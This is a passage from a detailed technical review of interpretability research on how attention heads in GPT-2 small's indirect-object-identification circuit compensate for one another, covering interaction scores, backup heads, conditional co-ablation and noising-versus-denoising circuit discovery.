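Aghilar and colleagues also tested the theorem on small trained networks. They added up the sizes of their own scores and divided by the size of each pairwise index, which gave ratios of up to 412. But under the theorem, an index of 1/4 should give a ratio of about 2. The ratios were most likely so large partly because they averaged the index over inputs before dividing, so its positive and negative values cancelled.

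XOR is a good reason to test every subset. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues suggest a greedy search, which needs less computation because it builds the best context by adding one variable at a time. They found it gave the same results as a full search on two public datasets, one of wine measurements and one of simulated particle collisions. But van Santen and colleagues show that the greedy search fails on a three-way XOR. No single partner changes the first input's gain, so the search stops immediately and reports no synergy, while the full search finds the entire effect.

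The paper leaves open whether anything like XOR occurs in the IOI circuit. Its 1,024 runs are enough to calculate the interaction for each of the 120 triples of heads, but it reports results only for single heads and pairs. It also doesn't compare its scores with the pairwise indices on this task.

### What "synergy" means when a subset lists the heads kept

For a pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues compare the gain from keeping both with the sum of the gains from keeping each one separately. They repeat this comparison for all 256 combinations of the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum, and its redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short.

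In the earlier AND example, the logit difference is 4 when both heads are kept and 0 otherwise, so the synergy is 4. Noising the same pair gives an interaction of −4. Synergy between kept heads therefore corresponds to a negative interaction under noising, and redundancy to a positive one.

Papers that start from the ablated heads often use "synergy" and "redundancy" the other way round. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, calls two heads synergistic when ablating both changes the output by 0.032 and their separate effects add up to only 0.018. It calls pairs redundant when the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and describes their heads as backups that can replace one another. But heads that can replace one another should have a joint effect larger than the sum. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines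 a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, ablating two first-layer heads together lowers the logit difference by 0.732, while their separate effects add up to 2.244. The paper calls this redundancy, but it is synergy under the definition of Aghilar and colleagues.

### Heads that seem useless alone

These scores are the basis for the earlier claim that activation patching hardly detects L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 because they contribute through pairs. The three heads have standalone gains of −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020 but synergistic scores of 1.018, 0.586 and 0.461.

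The claim depends on what "activation patching" means. The standalone gain is measured by keeping one head and ablating the other nine, whereas a standard noising sweep removes one head from an otherwise intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising sweep ranked all three heads in the top 12 of 144, and their denoising sweep ranked L9H9 and L10H0 in the top three.

Their low standalone gains are also consistent with the original circuit. Without the S-inhibition heads, a name mover lacks the signal for which name to copy, so keeping it alone should help little. L4H11 passes information to the induction heads, a link that *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses to check its method of tracing connections. Without L5H5, much of L4H11's output goes unused. The synergy between these two heads is 0.282 and their redundancy is 0.000, as expected for two heads in series.

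A high synergistic score does not show that a head works in pairs, because the largest gain can come from a context with up to nine other heads. L10H0's score of 1.018 may therefore combine many interactions, including some among three or more heads.

The S-inhibition heads' scores depend strongly on the choice of baseline. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes them as cooperative heads that are hard to find because a fast approximation to patching gives them low individual scores. In the ten-head experiment, three of them have the highest standalone gains, even though all the name movers are ablated when those gains are measured. Other heads must therefore be copying the name, most likely the backup name movers.

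### Which groups cooperate and which overlap

Averaging the pair scores within and between groups gives the following results. The last two columns come from the analysis of 26 heads.

| Groups | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
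| Within name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Induction and name mover | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Within S-inhibition | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Previous token and S-inhibition | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Duplicate token and name mover | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
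| Name mover and previous token | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Duplicate token and previous token | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Among the ten heads, the induction and S-inhibition heads have the most synergy. This agrees with the negative noising interactions between the same groups in the previous section, and both results fit a chain in which the S-inhibition heads pass on the induction heads' signal. The duplicate token head L3H0 and the induction head L5H5 have the most redundancy, which makes sense because both signal that "John" has occurred before. They are only partial substitutes, since even in their worst contexts L3H0 adds 0.156 and L5H5 adds 0.222.

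Aghilar and colleagues misread some of their own numbers. They predicted that heads in the same group would mainly be redundant, and they report that the prediction held. Their table caption also describes pairs within the name mover and S-inhibition groups as dominated by redundancy. But the numbers show more synergy than redundancy in both groups, 0.272 against 0.165 for the name movers and 0.200 against 0.039 for the S-inhibition heads. The main text correctly describes the S-inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic.

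Another figure, the maximum for synergy minus redundancy, is impossible as printed. The appendix lists L5H5 and L7H3 as the most synergistic pair, at 0.193, but the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.380, so at least one of those four must score higher than 0.193.

### The largest of 512 gains

Taking the largest and smallest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the range. If a head's true gain were the same in all 512 contexts and the errors were independent, the largest measured gain would be about three standard errors too high and the smallest about three too low. The head would then get both a redundant and a synergistic score without interacting with any other head. The actual bias should be smaller because using the same prompts for every subset makes the errors correlated.

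For nearly all the head scores, the standard deviation across the five draws of prompts is at most 0.03. Even three standard deviations, or 0.09, would be too little to explain any of the three main synergistic scores. But this spread seems surprisingly small, because L9H9's noising effect in the previous section varied by about 0.6 between prompts, which implies a standard error of 0.11 for an average over 30 prompts. The two experiments' different ablations may explain the gap, but the five draws may also have contained very similar prompts. With an error of 0.11, L10H0's score of 1.018 would still be secure, while L4H11's 0.461 would be less so.

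Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues guard against this problem by adding a variable to the context only if it changes the gain by more than shuffled copies of that variable do. The ten-head experiment has no equivalent test. It could have used one draw of prompts to select each head's best and worst contexts and the other four to measure the gains there.

A second problem is that an extreme context may be unusual, and more prompts would not solve this. L8H6 gains 1.815 in its best context, but the score doesn't show whether it gains nearly as much in a hundred other contexts or in none. An average or a few percentiles over the 512 contexts would show this without further runs.

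### From ten heads to 26

Aghilar and colleagues report that the ranking of the groups hardly changed when they dropped one of the ten heads or swapped in others with the same roles, with rank correlations above 0.9. The ranking held up less well in the 26-head analysis, which is a harder test. Induction with S-inhibition still has the highest synergy minus redundancy, and duplicate token with induction still has the lowest, but much of the order in between changes. Five of the twelve rows in the table switch between mostly synergy and mostly redundancy, and the rank correlation between the two analyses is only about 0.5. Some of this change occurs because the larger groups contain different pairs.

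With 26 heads, each head has about 34 million contexts, too many to test, so the method has to sample. The scores suggest that the sample missed some important contexts. Every context in the ten-head experiment is also a context in the larger one, with the other 16 heads kept, so a complete analysis could not raise a head's smallest gain or lower its largest. The largest gain rose for all ten heads, and the smallest fell for nine, but L9H6's smallest gain rose from −1.214 to −1.061. Similarly, the synergy within the S-inhibition group fell from 0.200 to 0.148, although the six pairs are the same and their highest values should not have fallen.

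Because the range widens as heads are added, scores from studies of different sizes aren't comparable. L9H9's synergistic score rises from 0.586 among ten heads to 2.560 among 26. L8H6 has the highest standalone gain among the ten, but its gain drops to 0.017 among the 26, so it also seems useless alone. L8H6 itself is unchanged, but more of the other heads were missing when the experimenters measured it in the larger set.

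The negative name movers have the highest redundant scores among the 26 heads, at 3.068 for L10H7 and 2.701 for L11H10, even though they have no obvious substitutes. L10H7's score is the sum of its gain when kept alone (1.052) and its loss in its worst context (2.016). Copy suppression can explain both figures. As the previous section showed, the model tends to favour "John" when the circuit is missing, so a head that suppresses the favoured name helps. When the rest of the circuit is present, the model favours "Mary", so the head suppresses the correct name.

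The 26 heads differ slightly from those in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The analysis leaves out the backup name movers L9H7, L10H2 and L11H9 and includes L5H6, L11H3 and L11H6 instead. L10H2 is one of the two backups whose effects grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, so leaving it out excludes one of the clearest known cases of redundancy in the circuit.

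## Removing a known set to expose its backups

Testing every subset of heads in a whole model is impossible, but a researcher who already knows which heads perform a task can remove them and test which other heads then matter more. Gong and colleagues turned this approach into an algorithm called conditional co-ablation. It automates the second sweep that Wang and colleagues ran by hand to find the backup name movers.

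### How the algorithm scores a head

The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The algorithm then ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with all of S already ablated. It ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

score(h) = size of E(h | S) − size of E(h)

As before, E(h) is the single effect and E(h | S) is the incremental effect, but each is now a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

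To turn a list of logit changes into one number, the algorithm weights each token by its probability in the intact model and takes the variance of the changes. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. An ablation that lowers only Mary's logit by 1 has a size of 0.09. An ablation that lowers both logits by 1 has a size of zero, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changes to tokens with almost no probability in the intact model hardly count. The algorithm averages these sizes over the prompts to get the final score.

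Unlike the logit difference, this measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it mostly reflects changes that have little to do with the task. When Gong and colleagues ablated each known backup head with the name movers already removed, an average of only about 0.2% of the measured change lay along the direction that separates "Mary" from "John".

The number of runs grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of pairs. GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per prompt, compared with 10,441 for a full pairwise sweep. Llama 3.1-8B, with a primary set of three heads, takes 2,044 runs, compared with more than half a million. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 141 candidates with each name mover separately would take 423 joint runs and still miss interactions among three or more heads.

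### What the two proofs establish

A small example illustrates the first proof, which shows that scores based only on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless head. Suppose a model adds the outputs of three heads. The primary head outputs 4. The backup outputs 3 minus the primary head's output, or 0 if that is negative. The third head always outputs 0.

In the intact model, the backup head and the useless head both output 0. Ablating either changes nothing, and slightly increasing either one's output raises the total by the same amount. Once the primary head is ablated, the backup outputs 3, so ablating it as well lowers the total by 3. Ablating the useless head still changes nothing.

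The second proof shows that the change in a head's effect, E(h | S) − E(h), equals the sum of its interactions with members of S. For the three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three with a single name mover, three with a pair, and one with all three.

This identity applies to the change in effect but not to the score, which is a difference of two squares. An effect that grows from 0 to 1 scores 1, while an effect that grows from 3 to 3.5 scores 3.25. The score can therefore rank a head that was already important above a backup that previously had no effect.

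A head whose effect changes sign can also score badly. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the backup head L11H2 went from −0.359 to +0.237. If the logit difference were the only output, L11H2 would score about −0.07, because its effect became smaller in magnitude. The negative name movers can score badly for the same reason, since they help to compensate by suppressing "Mary" less, which shrinks their effect. So the algorithm is suited to finding heads that take over the work of the removed heads, but it may rank heads that only suppress the answer less near the bottom.

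### Ablating the name movers and their backups together

On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues compared the sum of the single losses in logit difference with the joint loss:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from ablating each head alone. The losses are roughly additive within each group, so the redundancy is between the groups, with an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Ablating the backups together reduces the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 when the name movers are already ablated. About half of the original logit difference of 2.57 remains after all 11 heads are ablated.

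Other researchers have found the same masking. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, reports that mean-ablating the three name movers slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, also reproduced the backup effect with group ablations. Erramilli tested three interactions between groups of heads, and the one between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions of new ablations the most. A strong interaction between these groups would be expected from copy suppression.

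The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference show where the compensation comes from:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups contribute 1.11 more than before, and the other 133 heads contribute 1.17 more. So the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads. The negative name movers are among the other 133, and their weaker suppression probably explains much of the rest.

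The paper's word for the backups, "dormant", also seems too strong, because these heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, the average size of the backups' outputs, relative to normal, rose from 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. The increase was almost exactly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, with no sudden switch-on. The algorithm works whether the backups respond gradually or suddenly, because it uses only the two endpoints.

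### How well the ranking recovers known backups

Gong and colleagues gave the algorithm the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups among the 141 remaining heads. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Ranking | Model states used | AUC |
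|---|---|---|
| Size of single effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removal | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects | Both | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states matters most. An unweighted measure of the change in logits still reaches 0.905, and applying the comparison to the gradient-based method raises its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. Unlike conditional co-ablation, however, the modified method needs the right and wrong answers for every prompt.

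The difference ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but is weaker at the top of the list, where a researcher would look first. Only four of its top eight heads are documented backups, and its top 20 contain about six. The ratio places almost six in the top eight and all eight documented backups in the top 20. Subtracting squared sizes also favours heads that were already important, a weakness the ratio avoids. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their default because the second proof applies to it more directly and because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is near zero. Their test did not clearly separate the two rankings (p = 0.064).

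The gap between conditional co-ablation and intact-model methods depends on how the output is measured. The current version of the paper uses the final position and the full vocabulary. An earlier version averaged over positions and used only the 192 highest-scoring tokens. In that version, the AUC was 0.909 for conditional co-ablation and 0.815 for the best gradient-based method, and one of two significance tests found no significant difference between them (p = 0.16). Conditional co-ablation scored higher in both versions, but the current gap of 0.276 may overstate its advantage.

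### Are the labels and the primary set doing the work?

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers, so a method that does the same has an advantage in matching their list. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model. They found five heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy her name but contribute little directly. Three are documented backups, and the other two, L11H1 and L11H6, are not on the original list. The algorithm's AUC on the new list was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

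This also suggests that some of the algorithm's apparent errors are real backups that the original list omits. The list may also include some that are not backups, since the total effects of three listed backups hardly changed in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment. An algorithm could therefore match the list perfectly and still give an imperfect account of the compensation.

It may be possible to find these heads without an ablation. On the second list, ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlates with the name movers' reached an AUC of 0.955. Much of this probably comes from favoring late layers, since all eight documented backups are in layers 9 to 11. Within those three layers, the ranking's AUC for the documented backups is 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. Correlation also can't show what a head does. In the earlier version of the paper, the top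 eight heads by correlation included both negative name movers and an S-inhibition head.

The choice of primary set clearly matters. The 16 sets of three heads that matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth, described earlier, gave average AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405 on two groups of prompts. Other parts of the circuit didn't work as primary sets either:

| Set ablated | Loss in logit difference | AUC for the backups |
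|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.941 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 0.688 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.359 |

Ablating the induction heads does almost five times as much damage as ablating the name movers, yet the backups then rank below average. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The S-inhibition result is harder to interpret because ablating these heads probably disturbs both the name movers and many of the backups.

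### Freezing heads at their normal outputs

A head's effect can grow after an ablation without the head repairing anything, so the freezing test checks for repair more directly. With the name movers ablated, the experimenter fixes a group of heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. These heads keep their usual contribution but can't respond to the loss. Any further fall in the logit difference measures how much the model relied on their response.

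Freezing the backups differs from ablating them, which also removes their usual contribution. With the name movers removed, ablating the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 1.02, while freezing them lowers it by 0.57. Freezing removes the 1.11 of extra direct contribution seen above, so other components must make up for about half of that loss. The negative heads are good candidates because of copy suppression.

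Gong and colleagues froze eight heads chosen in each of several ways:

| Heads frozen | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Largest effects after removal | 0.03 | 1 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Correlated with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 1.36 | 0 |

The loss of 0.90 shows that the selected heads' response matters to the task, but not that they are backups, since the gradient-based method's choices cause a larger loss and include no documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore use the test to check whether a group's response matters, not to rank selection methods. The largest loss, 1.97, probably comes partly from freezing the negative name movers, which keeps them suppressing "Mary" at full strength when they would otherwise suppress it less.

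Another result suggests that the selected heads are a mixture. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers one by one and at each stage measured the average loss from ablating one more head. For the documented backups, this loss rose from 0.046 with all name movers present to 0.102 with none. For the algorithm's top eight heads, it rose only from 0.112 to 0.136. Many of these heads must already have mattered in the intact model, as expected from a score that favours growth in large effects.

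### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues next tested whether the algorithm could repair an incomplete circuit. They began with a version of the IOI circuit that lacks the backups, added eight heads chosen in different ways, and measured incompleteness, which is lower when the circuit and the full model respond more similarly to knockouts.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.474 |
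| With 8 random heads | 0.499 |
| With the algorithm's top 8 | 0.236 |
| With the 8 largest effects after removal | 0.181 |
| With the documented backups | 0.300 |

Adding the algorithm's choices reduces incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 and works better than adding the documented backups. A simpler score, which ranks heads by the size of their effect after the name movers are removed, works better still. It skips the comparison with the intact model, which also eliminates almost half of the runs.

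Gong and colleagues reply that the simpler score doesn't identify the backups. Its top eight heads include only one of them, and freezing those eight barely affects the task. Both points are correct, and they favor conditional co-ablation for finding which heads took over, but this evidence gives no reason to prefer it for building a circuit that behaves like the model under knockouts. The paper presents the fall in incompleteness as support for the algorithm, which is a little awkward because a score that misses nearly all the backups does better on that measure.

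A knockout test modestly favours conditional co-ablation. The experimenters ablated the name movers plus eight heads chosen by each method, and compared the result, prompt by prompt, with ablating the name movers plus the documented backups. The logit differences from the two ablations differed by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads, 1.71 for the simpler score and 2.70 for the gradient-based method. A gap of 0.99 is large relative to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, and random heads did only 0.25 worse.

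The knockout test also shows why finding backups and switching off a behaviour are different tasks. Accuracy on the IOI task was 78% after ablating the name movers and the algorithm's choices. Replacing those choices with the documented backups gave 71%, and replacing them with the gradient-based choices gave 18%, because ablating the gradient-based choices also damages other parts of the mechanism.

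### Other mechanisms and models

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with documented backup heads, so tests elsewhere need a different standard. Gong and colleagues created one by ablating a primary set, freezing one other head at a time, and recording the loss as that head's contribution to the repair. They then checked whether the algorithm's scores, calculated on separate prompts, ranked the heads in the same order. They did this for four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, with three prompt templates each.

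| Primary set | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases and averaged 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. This is evidence of a real but very weak relationship, so on average a head's rank is a poor predictor of how much it contributes to the repair.

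The test itself may partly explain the low correlations. Most heads repair almost nothing, so their order is close to random, which lowers the correlation. The variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found also limits how well scores from one set of prompts can predict repair on another. For the name movers, the algorithm recovered the known backups well even though the correlation was only 0.204, so the similar figure for induction heads is somewhat encouraging. The correlations for the other two groups are close to zero, and the algorithm would be hard to rely on there.

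The second test covered eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which induction heads can do. In each model, the experimenters took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. For each ranking, they ablated these four together with the ranking's top ten heads, then divided the drop in performance by the drop when the ten added heads were random. A ratio of 1 means the ranking did no better than random selection.

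| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Gradient-based estimate | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
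| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beats random heads in all eight models, but so do single ablation, the gradient-based method and taking the next ten induction heads. It beats the next induction heads in five models. Its average score over the six model families is 6.70, slightly below the gradient-based method's 6.86, and depends heavily on Qwen. Without Qwen, it averages 3.55, below single ablation (4.41), the next induction heads (3.77) and the gradient-based method (3.76).

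The results give no clear evidence that removing the primary set first finds heads that intact-model methods miss. One likely reason is that induction heads share the work in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues argue in the earlier version of the paper, which would leave few hidden heads for the algorithm to expose. The test also favors heads whose removal harms performance, and the IOI knockout experiment had shown that such harm is a poor guide to finding backups. The test therefore supports the claim that the algorithm picks heads that matter to the task, but it barely checks whether they are backups.

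Other behaviours may be predictable without interaction terms. Erramilli modelled how interventions change refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B as a sum of separate effects. After calibration, this additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on held-out interventions, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it. Testing an additive prediction on a few joint ablations first would show whether a search for backups is worth running.

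### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires a primary set as input, but an incomplete set can be enough. With only one name mover ablated, the AUC for the backups was 0.94, the same as with all three, and with two it was 0.97. These averages can hide differences between individual heads. For example, L11H2 responded when all three name movers were ablated but not when only L9H9 was.

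Including irrelevant heads does more harm than omitting relevant ones. Adding one irrelevant head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher unsure about a head should therefore probably leave it out of the set.

An automated ranking could supply the set, but a ranking by noising effects underrates heads that have good backups, such as the name mover L9H6. In the earlier version of the paper, Gong and colleagues started from the top three heads of a gradient-based ranking. Ablating these heads lowered the logit difference by 1.28. Also ablating four heads chosen by conditional co-ablation increased the drop to 3.11, compared with 1.69 for four random heads. But the added heads looked less like dormant backups than those found by starting from the true name movers, and they did no better on a faithfulness test than the next four heads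 in the original ranking.

A denoising sweep looks like a better starting point for IOI, since it ranked the three name movers highest, but it is hard to know where to cut off the ranking. The next three heads are backups, and a researcher who included them in the primary set would exclude them from the search for backups.

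## Using both patching directions to sort connections into AND, OR and additive

Conditional co-ablation starts from a set of already identified heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looks for substitutes without such a set and without patching every combination. It builds one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compares the two.

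They patch connections instead of heads, as in path patching. The IOI circuit has 1,041 connections as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* counts them, and the full model has more than ten times as many, which makes over 50 million pairs. Building two circuits instead of one at most doubles the cost of the search. Each connection then gets a label:

| In the noising circuit | In the denoising circuit | Label |
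|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

### A receiver with two senders

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a toy network in which two senders, A1 and A2, feed one receiver. Both senders output 1, except in the additive case, where A2 outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the receiver's inputs, the AND receiver outputs x − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The OR receiver outputs x, capped at 1, and the additive receiver outputs x.

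| Receiver | Both senders kept | Only A1 | Only A2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Connections show the same asymmetry as heads. When both connections are kept, noising one changes the output for AND and additive receivers but not for OR. When neither is kept, denoising one changes the output for OR and additive receivers but not for AND.

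### Why a greedy search keeps one OR connection

The derivation assumes that the experimenter tests each connection with all the others in their starting state, but many discovery methods don't work this way. ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each receiver, it gives one incoming connection its corrupted value and uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search.

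Suppose ACDC reaches the OR receiver and tests A1 first. Corrupting A1 doesn't change the receiver's output, so A1 stays corrupted. Corrupting A2 now lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps A2. If it had started with A2, it would have kept A1. The search measures the single effect of whichever connection comes first and the incremental effect of the other, so the circuit includes only one of the two substitutes, depending on the search order.

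The heads in a layer run in parallel and have no natural order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that merely renumbering them gave different ACDC circuits of similar quality.

Chen and colleagues also tested edge attribution patching (EAP) and Edge Pruning. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection with all the others intact, so under noising it finds neither OR connection. Edge Pruning learns how much of each connection to keep, balancing closeness to the full model against the size of the circuit. It keeps one OR connection, since the second adds size without improving the match, and the starting values determine which one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that learned masks like this avoid the dependence on search order but add settings of their own, such as the learning rate and the size penalty.

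Under denoising, all three methods find both OR connections. With AND pairs, ACDC and Edge Pruning find one connection and EAP finds none.

With EAP, an OR pair appears only in the denoising circuit, so the rule correctly labels both connections OR. With ACDC or Edge Pruning, one of the two also appears in the noising circuit, so the rule labels that one additive and the other OR. An AND pair under these two methods likewise gets one AND label and one additive label. ACDC and Edge Pruning would therefore mislabel one of the two connections in every two-sender AND or OR gate, even in a network made of perfect gates.

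### Removing one or two connections

To check the labels in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections with the same label from the same receiver, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. If the labels are right, removing one AND connection should do as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection should do almost no damage, while removing two should do a lot. For additive connections, the damage from removing two together should equal the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

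They report how much of the effect on the output remains in each state, measured by KL divergence. Subtracting those figures from the value with both connections kept gives the losses:

| Label | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| Additive | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

The interactions have the signs expected under noising. The selection of connections partly explains this agreement, because a connection gets the OR label only if removing it alone seemed to matter little. The joint losses are better evidence because neither circuit was built by removing chosen pairs.

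However, KL divergence can make additive connections look like OR pairs because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Two equal connections whose effects add up in logits could therefore produce four times as much KL divergence together as either does alone. Likewise, the effects in the last row, which are almost perfectly additive in KL divergence, may overlap somewhat in logits. Repeating the test with the logit difference would settle this.

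### Completeness and faithfulness

A circuit with only one connection from each OR gate can reproduce the model's behaviour, but removing that circuit leaves the other OR connections working. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and additive connection but only one per OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every OR and additive connection but only one per AND gate. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the model after knocking out the same parts of both.

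The experiments covered IOI, the greater-than task and an agreement task, in which the model should complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". For each discovery method, Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit with a combined circuit of the same size, chosen by adding or averaging the scores from both directions. These are the IOI accuracies after removing circuits of 1,000 connections, where lower means more complete:

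| Method | Noising circuit removed | Denoising circuit removed | Combined circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The combined circuits were also more complete than the noising ones on the other two tasks. On IOI, completeness improved most for EAP, as expected from a method that misses both OR connections under noising. With 5,000 connections, accuracy was 0.29 after removing EAP's noising circuit and 0.09 after removing its combined circuit.

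Most of this gain comes from denoising alone. Across all three methods and six circuit sizes on IOI, removing the denoising circuit gives an accuracy within five percentage points of removing the combined circuit. A researcher who only wants to switch off a behaviour could therefore skip the noising search and get nearly the same result.

More damage also doesn't always mean a more complete circuit, since removing the 26 IOI heads does more damage than removing every head in the model. Chen and colleagues chose the removal measure because the older incompleteness score varied too much between samples of knockouts. But the combined circuit also did better on the older score, with 0.3 over 30 sampled knockouts, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for the three original methods. This supports the method more strongly than the removal result does, because more damage alone doesn't improve the older score.

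The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits, except with EAP, where the combined circuit was clearly the most faithful. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledged no significant overall difference in faithfulness, which made it hard to show that their circuits were superior. The published version omits this admission and adds a small unlearning experiment. Removing the circuit for harmful responses lowered the model's accuracy at producing them from 92.7% to 13.2% with the combined method, 29.2% with EAP and 31.4% with Edge Pruning. The experiment measures only harmful responses, so part of the combined method's advantage could come from general damage to the model.

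The theory predicts this lack of a gain in faithfulness, because a second OR connection is unnecessary while the first works. So the case for the method depends on completeness and on whether the labels are informative.

### Variation between runs

If a search keeps an arbitrary member of each OR pair, repeated searches should disagree. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that appeared in one circuit of a pair but not in the other. The combined method reduced this average difference in every case. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the reductions were:

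| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

Two such circuits can differ by up to 2,000 connections, so the reductions are at most about 5% of that maximum. Chen and colleagues attribute the reductions to recovering complete OR gates.

A simpler explanation for Edge Pruning's reductions, which are the largest, is that its combined circuit comes from averaging two separately trained masks. Averaging usually makes results more stable, whatever they measure. Averaging two noising masks trained from different starting values would be a fair control.

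OR gates can't explain all the variation either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that EAP's circuits for the IOI task changed when only the names in the prompts changed. EAP does not choose between the members of an OR pair, so this variation must have another cause.

### Which heads the labels connect

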